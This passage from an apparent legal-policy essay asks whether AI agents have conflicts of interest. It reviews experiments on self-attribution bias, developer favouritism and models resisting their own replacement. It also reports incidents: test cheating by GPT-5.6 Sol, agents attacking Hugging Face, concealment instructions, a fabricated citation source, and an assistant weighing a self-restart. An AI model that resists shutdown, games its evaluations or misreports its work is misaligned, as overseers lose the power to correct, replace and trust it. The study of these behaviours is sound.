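Lawyers' professional rules suggest one way to make that connection. In American legal practice, one lawyer's conflict generally counts as a conflict for every lawyer in the firm (Davis and Johnston, 2009, *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*). A lawyer may have to turn down a case because of a colleague's client whom she has never met, and nobody has to prove that she cares about that client. A developer has much more control over its model than one lawyer has over another, since it can retrain the model or change its instructions. The comparison calls for caution because lawyers in a firm may share income and confidential information, while a model has no share in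 its developer's income. But the rule shows that the law sometimes treats a person as conflicted because of where she works, with no inquiry into her wishes.

Inherited conflicts are the best answer to the claim that an agent wants nothing, because documents can prove the developer's stake. But they don't cover all of the mail-order firm's decisions. For example, the developer has little stake in whether one piece of payment code goes live today.

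### Agents that answer to several principals

An agent without personal interests may still receive conflicting instructions. A typical agent follows rules from the developer that trained its model, the operator that deploys it, and the user who gives it a task. If it owes loyalty to more than one of them, it can have a conflict of duties. *Mothew* and *Weinberger* show that such a conflict requires no personal gain.

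Kolt describes a case in which two customers' AI agents negotiate a price, and the same company developed and runs both agents. Neither agent has anything to gain. The company, however, has one customer who wants a high price and another who wants a low one, and it may prefer a quick sale to getting either customer the best price. Human fiduciaries can sometimes deal with such conflicts by getting informed consent from every principal. Kolt thinks this would be highly impractical for a popular AI system, which might have millions of principals.

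The difficulty with this argument is that taking someone's instructions isn't the same as owing them loyalty. A shop assistant answers a customer's questions but works for the shop. If the mail-order firm let its agent talk to shoppers, they might be in the same position as that customer, and the agent would not be disloyal to them if it recommended the firm's most profitable shoes. Kolt leaves open whose interests an agent should serve, and asks whether the companies that pay to develop agents may expect some service in return.

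Genasci Smith and colleagues want developers and deployers to owe users a duty of loyalty, but they accept that existing agency law probably doesn't impose one, because an agency relationship requires the principal to have direct control over the agent's actions. They think creating the duty would take a statute or a regulation. So for many consumer products, the conflict of duties depends on a duty that legislators haven't yet imposed.

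The mail-order firm has a better case, because it engaged the agent to run its software operations, and the developer should not also make that agent act as a salesman. A rule giving the firm's instructions priority over the developer's would resolve conflicts between them, but only if the developer had trained the agent to follow it.

### Goals that make staying in service useful

Another argument is that an agent's task can give it a stake in whether it is replaced. The argument assumes only that the agent chooses whatever makes its goal most likely to be achieved, not that it fears being switched off or wants to survive. Kolt quotes a compatible remark by Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey that robots don't necessarily care about money but "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize".

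Suppose the mail-order firm has told its agent to move the order database to new servers by the end of the month. The agent scores 1 if the move succeeds and 0 if it fails. It estimates that the probability of success is 0.9 if it stays and 0.6 if a successor takes over, so staying raises its expected score by 0.3. If the firm asks whether to switch to the rival model, an agent that maximises its expected score will advise against it, purely because staying makes the job more likely to be finished.

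If the figures are reversed, with a probability of 0.6 if the agent stays and 0.9 if the successor takes over, the same agent will recommend its own replacement. If the two probabilities are equal, it has no preference. By contrast, a manager who votes on a plan to abolish his job stands to lose his salary even if his successor is better.

The agent can only act on its own estimates, which may be wrong. The successor may have the 0.9 chance of success and the agent only 0.6, while the agent believes the opposite. It will then argue for staying, and if the firm follows its advice, the chance of success falls by 0.3. The agent also has to compare its own ability with that of a model it may never have seen, and Davis would not trust a person to make that comparison fairly.

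If the agent's estimates are right and its goal is exactly the firm's, there is no conflict, because keeping the agent is also best for the firm. Even with perfect estimates, a conflict can arise if the goal leaves out something the firm cares about. Suppose a successful move is worth $100,000 to the firm, and the rival model would save it $40,000 in fees. Keeping the agent is worth 0.9 × $100,000, or $90,000. Replacing it is worth 0.6 × $100,000 plus the $40,000 saving, or $100,000. The firm should replace the agent, but an agent that considers only whether the move succeeds will still advise against being replaced.

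The agent's stake in staying is greatest when the firm changes its mind about the goal, which is also when the firm most needs to be able to replace it. If the firm cancels the move and wants a new agent for other work, the old goal has no chance of success under the successor. For an agent still pursuing that goal, staying is then worth 0.9 instead of 0.3.

Kolt notes that some researchers think a tendency to resist being shut down could arise in this way, without anyone designing it. As a possible remedy, he mentions training agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, so that they ask for clarification. Such an agent could treat the firm's wish to replace it as information about the goal.

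This applies to real systems only to the extent that they compare what will happen with and without them, and have goals that extend beyond the point at which they might be replaced. An agent whose goal ended with each day's work would have no reason to care who did the work next month. We can't learn from the arithmetic whether a given model meets these conditions, so we also need experiments on how far models favour themselves.

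The argument has a familiar human counterpart in the unpaid founder of a charity who is sure that nobody else could run it. He has no salary to protect, and everything he says about his successor may be sincere, but few people would let him decide alone whether to step down. Davis attributes to Charles de Gaulle the remark that the cemeteries are full of indispensable men, and suggests that the professor remind his vice-president of it.

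### Whether the problem is only a faulty objective

A critic can accept all this arithmetic and still deny that it has anything to do with conflicts of interest. On this view, the agent ignored the $40,000 saving because somebody had given it an incomplete goal, and when it overestimated its chances, it made a bad forecast. Both are product defects. The firm should test for them, and a careless developer should be liable for breaching a duty of care, so there is no need to borrow rules that judges wrote for trustees.

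Kolt's work gives this objection some support. He argues that human agents mostly cause harm through disloyalty, while the problem with AI agents is often incompetence, as when a customer service agent misstates a company's policy in response to an unfamiliar question. The same distinction exists in fiduciary law, as *Mothew* shows.

The critic is right about where such a stake comes from, but testing and a duty of care would not necessarily deal with it. An agent that misreads price lists will sometimes choose a supplier that is too expensive and sometimes a cheap one whose goods are poor. Errors that come from a stake are biased in one direction, and they occur in decisions that affect the agent or its maker. The firm can list those decisions before it knows whether this agent's objective has a fault.

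A duty of care is also poorly suited to choices that look reasonable individually. The $450 purchase was within the user's limit, and he could see a problem with it only if he knew about the $425 offer, which the agent never showed him. A developer could design a test where the developer knows about both offers, but in ordinary use often only the agent will have seen them.

If the agent also writes the tests or interprets the results, as it might with the payment code, the firm is relying on the agent's judgment to check that same judgment.

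The firm also cannot write a complete objective. Kolt cites the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law, as do Riedl and Desai, for the point that a duty of loyalty saves the principal from having to list everything the agent must not do. If a firm could list every consideration relevant to replacing its agent, it would have little need for anyone's judgment on the matter.

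The firm can still use the objection to decide when to relax the rule. A director who owns shares in a supplier can sell them and then vote on the supplier's contract. Correcting an agent's objective similarly removes its stake. If independent tests showed that an agent assessed its rivals accurately and took account of everything the firm valued, the firm would have much less reason to take the decision away from it. The firm would need that evidence before relaxing the rule, just as a board would want to know that the director had sold the shares.

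### Deterrence and reservation

Conflict-of-interest law protects principals in two ways. It deters disloyalty by holding fiduciaries liable for it, and it can take a decision away from a fiduciary who has a conflict. Many scholars consider deterrence more important. Kolt quotes the trust law professor Robert Sitkoff, who calls it the "functional core of fiduciary obligation". He also quotes Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who note that criminal law punishes bank robbers rather than searching everyone who enters a bank. Taking a decision away from a fiduciary, or reservation, is more like searching everyone, because it applies before any disloyalty has occurred.

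Deterrence has no direct effect on an AI agent, since nobody can collect damages from it. Giving agents their own money might give them something to lose, but Kolt cites Matthew Oliver's argument that a program designed to care about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. An agent that valued its freedom would be no better, since it would have a reason to resist being switched off.

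Developers and deployers do have assets, so liability can deter them from exploiting inherited conflicts. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require them to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent's decisions, and would forbid them from steering users towards their own products in ways that materially harm the users' interests. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, proposed in June 2026, would prohibit agents from benefiting their providers at users' expense. The brief acknowledges that private lawsuits would not be enough. Users can't see that an agent has steered them, and even if they found out, each would usually have lost too little, perhaps $25, to make going to court worthwhile.

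Reservation does not depend on the threat of punishment. If the order database rejects every change that an engineer has not approved, the agent cannot make an unapproved change, whether or not it has interests. The objection that software has no interests is therefore weaker against this part of the law. It may show that a particular reservation is unnecessary, but not that reservation would fail.

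A firm has a special reason to reserve the decision about replacing an agent, because an agent that made this decision itself would control the only sanction that works against it. Kolt lists three ways of enforcing an agent's obligations: ending the relationship, imposing legal penalties, and relying on informal sanctions such as damage to reputation. Legal penalties and damage to reputation have little effect on software, which leaves the firm's power to stop using the agent.

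With human fiduciaries, though, deterrence also helps reservation work. A Delaware manager has a reason to tell the neutral directors everything material, because their approval protects him only if he does. An AI agent risks nothing by leaving a competitor's quote out of its report. Enriques and Zetzsche fear that directors would be slow to notice such gaps. Experienced directors know that a chief executive may choose which figures to show them, but they may be less suspicious of a machine that seems objective.

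The firm would have to get the facts another way. Kolt notes that developers can design agents to record their activities automatically, which is an advantage over human agents. Before approving a monitoring service, the engineer could check those records for every quote the agent had received, including any it had left out of its recommendation.

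## Experiments on whether AI systems favour themselves

The agent's records might show the engineer that a quote was missing, but not whether the agent would have left it out if its own developer had nothing to sell. Courts have the same problem with people, because nobody can rerun a board meeting with a stranger owning the field. Researchers can do something similar with a language model by giving it the same decision many times, changing only who did the work or who stands to gain, and seeing whether its judgment changes.

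If a model's judgement changes when researchers vary something, whatever they varied must be the cause, but it isn't always a stake in the outcome. A model that grades its own payment code too generously may have nothing to gain from the code going live. It may also be a poor judge of code, in which case it will make mistakes about everyone's work, including its own.

### Self-attribution bias

Coding agents often review their own work before it goes live. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten models do this. In the baseline condition, a user's message in a new conversation showed the model a piece of code or a proposed action, which the model rated from 0 to 10. In the other conditions, the item appeared as the model's own work, either in the reply it was still writing or in an earlier turn. Every model showed self-attribution bias in at least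 some of the tasks, meaning that it rated the same action more favourably when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

In one task the models wrote patches, which are changes to existing code, for real problems in public software projects. Each project's own tests showed whether a patch worked. Khullar and colleagues used a statistic called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

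When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99, meaning that it ranked about 1 in 100 pairs of working and failing patches in the wrong order. The AUROC fell to 0.92 (8 in 100) when the patch came from an earlier turn and to 0.89 (11 in 100) when the model rated the patch in the same reply. Ratings rose more for failing patches, which a review is meant to catch, than for working ones.

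In another task, the researchers planted code comments disguised as instructions from a project's maintainers, which led the models to write insecure patches. They then asked the models whether to approve the patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a compromised patch when it was presented as the model's own work.

Simply stating who had written the code had very little effect. When a new conversation attributed the code to the reviewing model or to another model, the average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point. The bias was also much weaker, and often absent, when the conversation presented another model's code as the reviewer's own. On essays that the models had not written, a table of results shows seven of the ten models rating an essay more harshly when the conversation attributed it to them, although the accompanying text describes favourable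 shifts as more common. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer before answering did not reliably reduce the bias.

The effect doesn't seem to come from the model having a stake. A manager protecting his reputation would go easy on any work attributed to him, whereas labelling work as the model's own hardly changed its judgement. Khullar and colleagues compare the effect with commitment bias, people's tendency to stick with a course of action because they chose it, but they leave the mechanism open. Although the model lacks independence in Davis's sense, the effect is only a predictable error if a conflict of interest requires a stake.

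The mail-order firm should still not accept the agent's approval of its own payment code at the end of the session in which it wrote that code. This particular bias may be easy to remedy, though, since moving the code to a new conversation largely avoids it. The firm should also ask how the developer tested the agent as a reviewer. The AUROC stayed at 0.99 on other models' code, even when the conversation presented that code as the reviewer's own, so a test with stock examples would have missed the problem. All these tasks were short, and nobody yet knows how large the bias becomes over a long working session.

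### Self-preference and the 2026 correction

An older line of research tests which of two answers a model prefers when it wrote one of them. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. It is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Later studies therefore used only questions on which the model's answer was worse by some outside standard, such as an answer key, and counted every vote for that answer as bias.

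Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a flaw in that method. A model that can't solve a mathematics problem often can't recognise the right solution either, so it will pick its own wrong answer fairly often, but it might pick another model's wrong answer just as often. They therefore gave the judge a second comparison, with the same question and the same better answer, but with another model's wrong answer in place of the judge's own. Only the difference between the rates at which the judge picks the two wrong answers counts as self-preference.

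On mathematics problems that it had got wrong, Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured its own answer 54.1% of the time. It favoured other models' wrong answers about 34% of the time, so its corrected figure was 20.0 percentage points. Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, favoured its own wrong answers 32.9% of the time. Its corrected figure was minus 4.7 points, which means that it favoured other models' wrong answers slightly more often than its own.

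Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier papers with this correction, using 37,448 comparisons. Only 51% of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant. On average, the judge's general uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the older method had measured. Most of that effect was ordinary error, like that of the solicitor in *Mothew*, who served his client badly without being disloyal.

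On a broad multiple-choice exam, 7 of 11 models still favoured their own wrong answers significantly more than other models' wrong answers, and larger models tended to show more self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues don't dispute that self-preference exists, but they warn that the remaining preference could have other causes. For instance, a model might favour a certain style of argument and also write in that style.

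Their correction does not undermine the finding on self-attribution bias. Khullar and colleagues showed the reviewer the same patch in both conditions, so a reviewer who couldn't tell whether the patch worked would have the same trouble in both.

### Telling a model that it is another model

If the remaining self-preference is about the self, it should favour whichever model the system identifies itself as. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) tested this almost by accident. The researchers gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to put one of two model names after each. On the public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all favoured their own names for the pleasant words. GPT-4o did so in about 90% of its choices when the rival was Claude. When the researchers used GPT-4o through the interface for programmers,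 the figure dropped to 51%, no better than chance.

The likely reason is that a website gives the model hidden instructions that begin by identifying the model, while the API doesn't. Lehr and colleagues therefore added a line telling the model which one it was. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini in 94% of its choices when told that it was ChatGPT, and in 0.2% when told that it was Gemini. It even favoured "Kingo", a model that doesn't exist, when told that it was Kingo.

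In the next experiments, models rated a medical chatbot, a piece of security software, and a job candidate who had praised one of the models. In 20 of 24 tests, the model gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched its assigned identity. With the ChatGPT identity, GPT-4o rated the safety of a GPT-powered chatbot at 4.77 and a Gemini-powered one at 4.61. With the Gemini identity, it rated them at 4.57 and 5.12. The differences were small, none much larger than half a point, so they would change the outcome only when the options were otherwise close.

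When a model made by OpenAI was given the name Gemini, it favoured a product built on Google's technology, although neither the model nor OpenAI would gain from the product. The bias followed the assigned name even though the name was false. It is therefore hard to say whose stake the bias could reflect, whereas a self-dealing director has a personal interest in the deal he favours.

In ordinary use, the label is usually accurate. If the mail-order firm's agent knows which developer made it, the same bias will tend to favour that developer's monitoring service, much as a real stake would. The firm could remove the names from the quotes before the agent compares them, though the product descriptions might still reveal the supplier.

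### Favouring the developer

A contract can prove that a developer has a stake, but not that the stake affects its model's answers. The experiments in *Value Leakage* (2026) test for that effect by putting the same question to a model several times and changing only which AI company the question mentions.

In one test, a user asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years and mentioned that he might invest in a certain company. Claude models gave a lower probability when that company was Anthropic, their developer. GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini showed a slight bias against Google. The Claude result may not reflect favouritism, because a model may take the question to be partly about the company's own prospects. The results were similar for a second question, which was designed to rule out this explanation. It asked whether any company would reach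 human-level AI with language models, and mentioned a particular company only as a tag at the end of a sceptical tweet.

Another user had an interesting job and an offer of a better-paid but duller one. He asked only for relevant research papers with two-sentence summaries. Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in 2026, sometimes cited a well-known paper on how employees can reshape a dull job. It did so in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper were also more favourable to moving when Anthropic had made the offer. The user would have received a list of real papers either way and, like the shopper who never saw the $425 offer, could not have known what a different list would have contained.

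Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic. Most other models did so in fewer than 1% of theirs. This warning is better than silence, but it falls well short of what Delaware requires a conflicted manager to tell the neutral directors, because it doesn't identify the facts the adviser has left out.

The best-controlled of these tests is also the closest to an agent's daily work. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote four answers to each question, and the researchers randomly labelled them as the work of two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, then picked the best answer from a file. An unbiased judge would have chosen each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%,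 while Codex showed no preference between those two labels. On general questions, each agent favoured its own developer's model.

Both agents also preferred labels that belonged to more capable models, a shortcut unrelated to loyalty. This preference might also have explained the rest of the result if each agent rated its developer's model as more capable. But when the researchers asked the agents to rate the models' abilities, the ratings did not match their choices. The researchers remain cautious about the result for Codex, which ran on GPT-5.4, because that model showed no bias towards OpenAI in any of the other tests.

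Instructing the agents to load only the data "appropriate for a fair, objective assessment" removed the bias towards themselves in Claude Code but not in Codex. Instructing them to load only the questions and answers, which kept the labels from them, worked more reliably, removing the bias in both.

The results for Claude models are the best experimental evidence of an inherited conflict, since Anthropic stands to gain from an investor or a recruit. They don't establish how the bias arose, and they don't rank the developers fairly, because the researchers tried out most of the tests on Claude models first. The results for GPT models show that a developer's stake does not automatically pass to its model. A rule that presumes influence from position alone will therefore sometimes restrain an agent that has none of this bias, just as the rule in *Regal* applied to directors who had acted honestly.

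Another experiment in *Value Leakage* shows that a model's judgment can shift even when neither the model nor its developer stands to gain. The user asked for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that a bet would send money to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates on that side about nine times in ten, whereas an indifferent model would have done so half the time. GPT-5.6 did so in about 58% of cases. The Claude models often wrote in their reasoning that they would ignore the bet, while revising their figures until the estimate favoured the good cause.

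A firm that reads its agent's reasoning has more evidence about the agent than Lord Eldon had about trustees, but it can't assume that a denial of bias is true.

### Judging its own replacement

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, put 23 models in the position of a manager voting on whether to abolish his own job. They generated 1,000 scenarios, each with test scores for an AI system already in use and for a candidate to replace it. The candidate's average score was always higher, by up to five percentage points. Each model judged every scenario twice with the same scores, once as the system in use and once as the candidate.

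A model that keeps the incumbent both times is consistent, since so small a gain may not be worth the trouble of switching. A model that switches both times is also consistent. The self-preservation rate counts only the scenarios in which the model chooses to keep the incumbent when it is the incumbent and to switch when it is the candidate. Random answers would produce this pattern a quarter of the time, but they would produce the reverse equally often, and Migliarini and colleagues found the reverse extremely rare.

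The rates ran from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning, and 13 of the 23 models were above 40%. Newer models were not reliably better. For example, the rate was 20.3% for GPT-5.1 and 61.3% for GPT-5.2. The biased models cited switching costs and risks that the scenario had not mentioned when they were the incumbents, but dismissed the same costs when they were the candidates. The effect was greatest when the scores were close and shrank as the candidate's lead grew. This is a problem for the mail-order firm, which would have little need for advice if the rival model were far better.

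A refusal to switch could also be ordinary caution, so the researchers had the models judge the same scenarios as outsiders with no role in the contest. When the scores were close, the outsiders often kept the incumbent too. As the gap widened, they switched to the candidate, while the most biased models still refused to switch when they were the incumbent. Across the scenarios, the models' answers as candidates tracked their answers as outsiders, but their answers as incumbents did not. The distortion therefore came mainly from incumbents resisting replacement. Of all these experiments, this one comes nearest to showing that a personal stake affects a model's choices, although the stake was only a few words in a prompt. Migliarini and colleagues note that the rate measures choices, not motives.

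Another version of the experiment used published scores instead of invented ones and gave each model its real name. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed to be replaced by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time. This Gemini model favoured Google's products, whereas another had leaned slightly against Google when asked about the AI bubble. Finding no bias in one kind of decision is therefore poor evidence that there is none in another.

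Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest self-preservation rate, accepted replacement in 51% to 100% of cases, depending on the challenger, even when the challenger's published scores were lower. A firm that followed such advice could end up with a worse agent, so it would need someone else's judgment on the replacement just as much as a firm whose agent resisted being replaced.

Lynch and colleagues (2025) built a more dramatic scenario, in which an AI assistant that handles a company's email is threatened with replacement and can forward confidential documents to outsiders. Khullar and colleagues reused it to study how models judge such conduct afterwards. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. The threat was present in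 both conditions, so the difference in ratings is again self-attribution bias and doesn't show whether the model wishes to survive.

None of this explains where an AI system's stake in staying could come from. In the database example, it came from an unfinished job. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, produced one with much less, by giving five openly available models extra training on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. They trained one version of each model to identify as its weights (the file of numbers that training produces), another as the running process, and others as their model family, their objective or their preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes, plans or value judgments.

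The researchers then had a maintainer propose ending one of these things, which would not affect the quality of the work. The versions that identified with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. The versions that identified with the running process objected to stopping it 52 points more often, and those that identified with their objective objected to ending it only 8 points more often. Resistance to other changes mostly fell. The versions that identified with their weights approved their own shutdown and deletion 74% of the time when an identical copy would carry on elsewhere, compared with 18% when an unrelated model would take over.

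Hao and Ho created these dispositions on purpose, so their results don't show that any commercial agent has them. But the results weaken the claim that software can't treat anything as a loss, because a few plain statements about identity were enough to produce the dispositions. One version of a model treated a deletion as a serious loss, while another version of the same model hardly treated it as a loss at all. A firm can't tell by looking which kind it has bought, so it has a practical reason to withhold decisions on certain subjects, such as replacement, from the agent without first trying to establish what the agent cares about.

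### Role-play and ambiguous instructions

Critics object that experiments of this kind measure how a model interprets a strange prompt. In 2025, Schlatter and colleagues reported that some models resisted being shut down. Rajamanoharan and Nanda replied that year that conflicting instructions might explain the behaviour without any drive for self-preservation. A similar doubt applies to the replacement scenarios. A model told "you are the candidate" may treat this as an instruction to argue for the candidate, and may argue the other side just as strongly when its role changes.

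Migliarini and colleagues found evidence for both sides by adding single sentences to the prompt and remeasuring the self-preservation rate. These results are for two versions of Qwen3-30B, another Alibaba model.

| Added to the prompt | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The model is honest, helpful and harmless | 77.4% | 35.3% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
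| Put the company's utility before personal interests | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The critics can point to the fourth row, where one sentence about whose interests came first removed more than a third of the standard version's bias, as we would expect if the model had been unsure what its role required. The last row is harder for them to explain, because the standard version still favoured itself in nearly a third of the scenarios after a direct instruction to accept replacement. The comparison with outsiders is also evidence against pure role-play. If the models were only arguing for their assigned sides, as barristers do, both sides would depart from a neutral judgement, but mostly the incumbent did.

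Another criticism is that models can often tell when they are being tested, so experiments may understate the bias. The reasoning version's rate fell from 33.2% to 19.7% when the prompt announced an evaluation, and a similar notice reduced bias on average in the giraffe experiment. The first drop is weak evidence by itself, because the reasoning version's ordinary rate had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs.

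The objection that the prompts are contrived is weakest for the code reviews and the request for research papers, since people really ask AI systems for both. However, the code reviews show an error with no stake behind it. Among the realistic tests, the career question gives the clearest sign that a stake influenced the answer, and that stake is the developer's. The evidence that models defend their own position still comes mainly from invented scenarios.

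The role-play explanation offers the mail-order firm limited reassurance, because the firm's own instructions also give its agent a role. They may say that it is the firm's operations agent and should keep the systems running. If a few words like these are enough to make the agent argue for staying, the firm gets the same bad advice whether the agent is defending itself or playing a part.

The firm could run the two-role test on its own agent, with its usual instructions and real quotes. A high rate would be a good reason to ignore the agent's advice on replacement. A low rate would prove less, because the agent might be deferring to every challenger, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, or might have been trained specifically for the test. Migliarini and colleagues warn that such training would hide the bias without removing its cause.

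## Reports from deployed agents and the rules developers have written

Researchers invented the replacement scenarios, so a critic can argue that the models were role-playing. AI companies and outside testers have also reported cases that nobody designed to provoke self-interest. Most come from tests or training, but one involves an assistant in everyday use. The drawback is that nobody reran these cases with a different agent's interests at stake.

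### Cheating on tests

In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested using the same set-up. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

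The result depends almost entirely on how METR treats the cheated tasks. If they count as failures, which is METR's usual practice, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If they count as successes, it is over 270 hours. If METR excludes them, it is 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because this removes several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

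METR decided how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating without input from the model, as a reservation requires, but still could not reach a reliable figure because the model had spoiled the evidence. A company would have the same trouble if a manager could not vote on his own bonus but kept the accounts the board used to calculate it. In the mail-order firm, an engineer who approves the payment code because it passed its tests needs to know that the agent could not see or change those tests.

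METR relied instead on other test scores and the long-term trend in AI abilities, and judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had supplied those scores, and its legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it understood this review to be about confidential information and didn't change its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR was not fully independent, even if it was disinterested. METR itself warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

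In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Other agents misreported their own work. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* describes several cases that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. When summarising their progress on a task, some models added instructions to conceal their mistakes. Another model was asked to find a list of large lakes online. It got the answer from a programming tool instead, then uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as its source. A reviewer who checked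 the citation would have found a file that matched the answer.

### An assistant that read about its own shutdown

The case closest to a manager voting on his own job comes from inside OpenAI. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, a model working as a researcher's assistant read in the company's Slack chat that an update might shut down its running copy. In its reasoning log, the model described the situation as critical and considered setting up an outside task that could restart it. It dropped the idea, saved notes for a handover and warned the researcher privately. It then requested a missing access key and, after receiving it, moved itself to the new system.

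This agent treated its own continuity as important, but perhaps only because its user did. According to the log, the researcher wanted an agent that was always running. An agent with that instruction has the same reason to keep running as the one that had to finish moving a database. Marcus Williams, the OpenAI researcher who disclosed the episode, does not yet count it as misalignment, meaning a mismatch between the model's goals and what its developers expect, but he thinks a model's thoughts about its own shutdown could make other incidents worse. Only OpenAI has reported the episode, and no outsider has checked its account.

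The assistant behaved much as a director with a conflict of interest should, because it told the person in charge and did not interfere with the decision about the update. It also considered doing otherwise, and as far as the account shows, the choice was its own. A firm that wanted more certainty would prevent its agent from restarting itself.

### Frequency and motive

These cases show that agents face decisions about their own test results and continued operation outside invented scenarios, but not how often they handle those decisions badly. Astera's *Модель OpenAI сама добавляла инструкции об отказе от ограничений*, a Russian report on the September disclosures, cites OpenAI's warning that the cases came from different models and conditions and so can't be used to estimate an overall frequency.

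In a single training run, OpenAI counted 27 cases of a model adding unrelated instructions to its own working summaries. In one of them, the model wrote that it did not answer to corporations or governments, then ignored what it had written and carried on with its task. OpenAI described such cases as rare, but calculating a rate would also require the number of summaries the model wrote.

The number of reports also depends on how well developers look for misbehavior. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment, since this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR would be more worried if later models showed much less misbehavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in reported incidents could therefore mean either that models misbehave less or that developers detect less of it.

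A model's motive is even harder to establish. It might cheat because its training rewarded high scores, so it pursues any score it finds. Or it might have a stake in its own assessment, for instance because a poor result could lead someone to replace it. Wijk and colleagues' conclusion about the scorer fits the first explanation better, though it doesn't exclude the second. METR's belief that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats also fits the first explanation better.

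An agent that pursues scores should cheat just as readily when the score belongs to another model, while an agent protecting its own position should cheat more when the score is its own. An incident record covers only one of these conditions, so testing the two explanations requires giving an agent the same opportunity to cheat under both, as the two-role replacement experiment did.

A proper investigation could still narrow the possibilities. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

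Either explanation would make an agent unfit to judge its own test results, though only the second involves a stake. The mail-order firm can keep the tests out of the agent's reach without knowing which explanation is right. But it needs to know that to work out which other decisions to take away from the agent, because an agent that chases scores can't be trusted with anyone's tests, including those of a rival's code.

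### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Developers sometimes ask their own models to judge themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the share was close to nothing at the start of the year, and that Claude also collaborated with staff on about 90% of their work. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings.

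The direction of any bias is unclear. A high figure might attract investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It might also encourage the government regulation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a few days earlier. The experiments on self-attribution bias don't settle the matter, because they tested whether models could recognise bad work, not whether they could say who had led it. Anthropic's stake in the figure is a good reason to want another rater, but it isn't evidence that 26% is too high or too low.

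Using Anthropic's staff as raters instead of the model would remove the self-rating but leave the company's stake, and it might not be more accurate. In February 2026 Anthropic used a staff survey in assessing the risks of automated research. METR (2026) reviewed that assessment in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

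Anthropic later invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate and notes that Anthropic's own estimate, published about six weeks before, was at least 1.5 times. METR's conclusion is consistent with that estimate, but it can't be used to check the 26%, which measures Claude's share of the work rather than the speed of progress.

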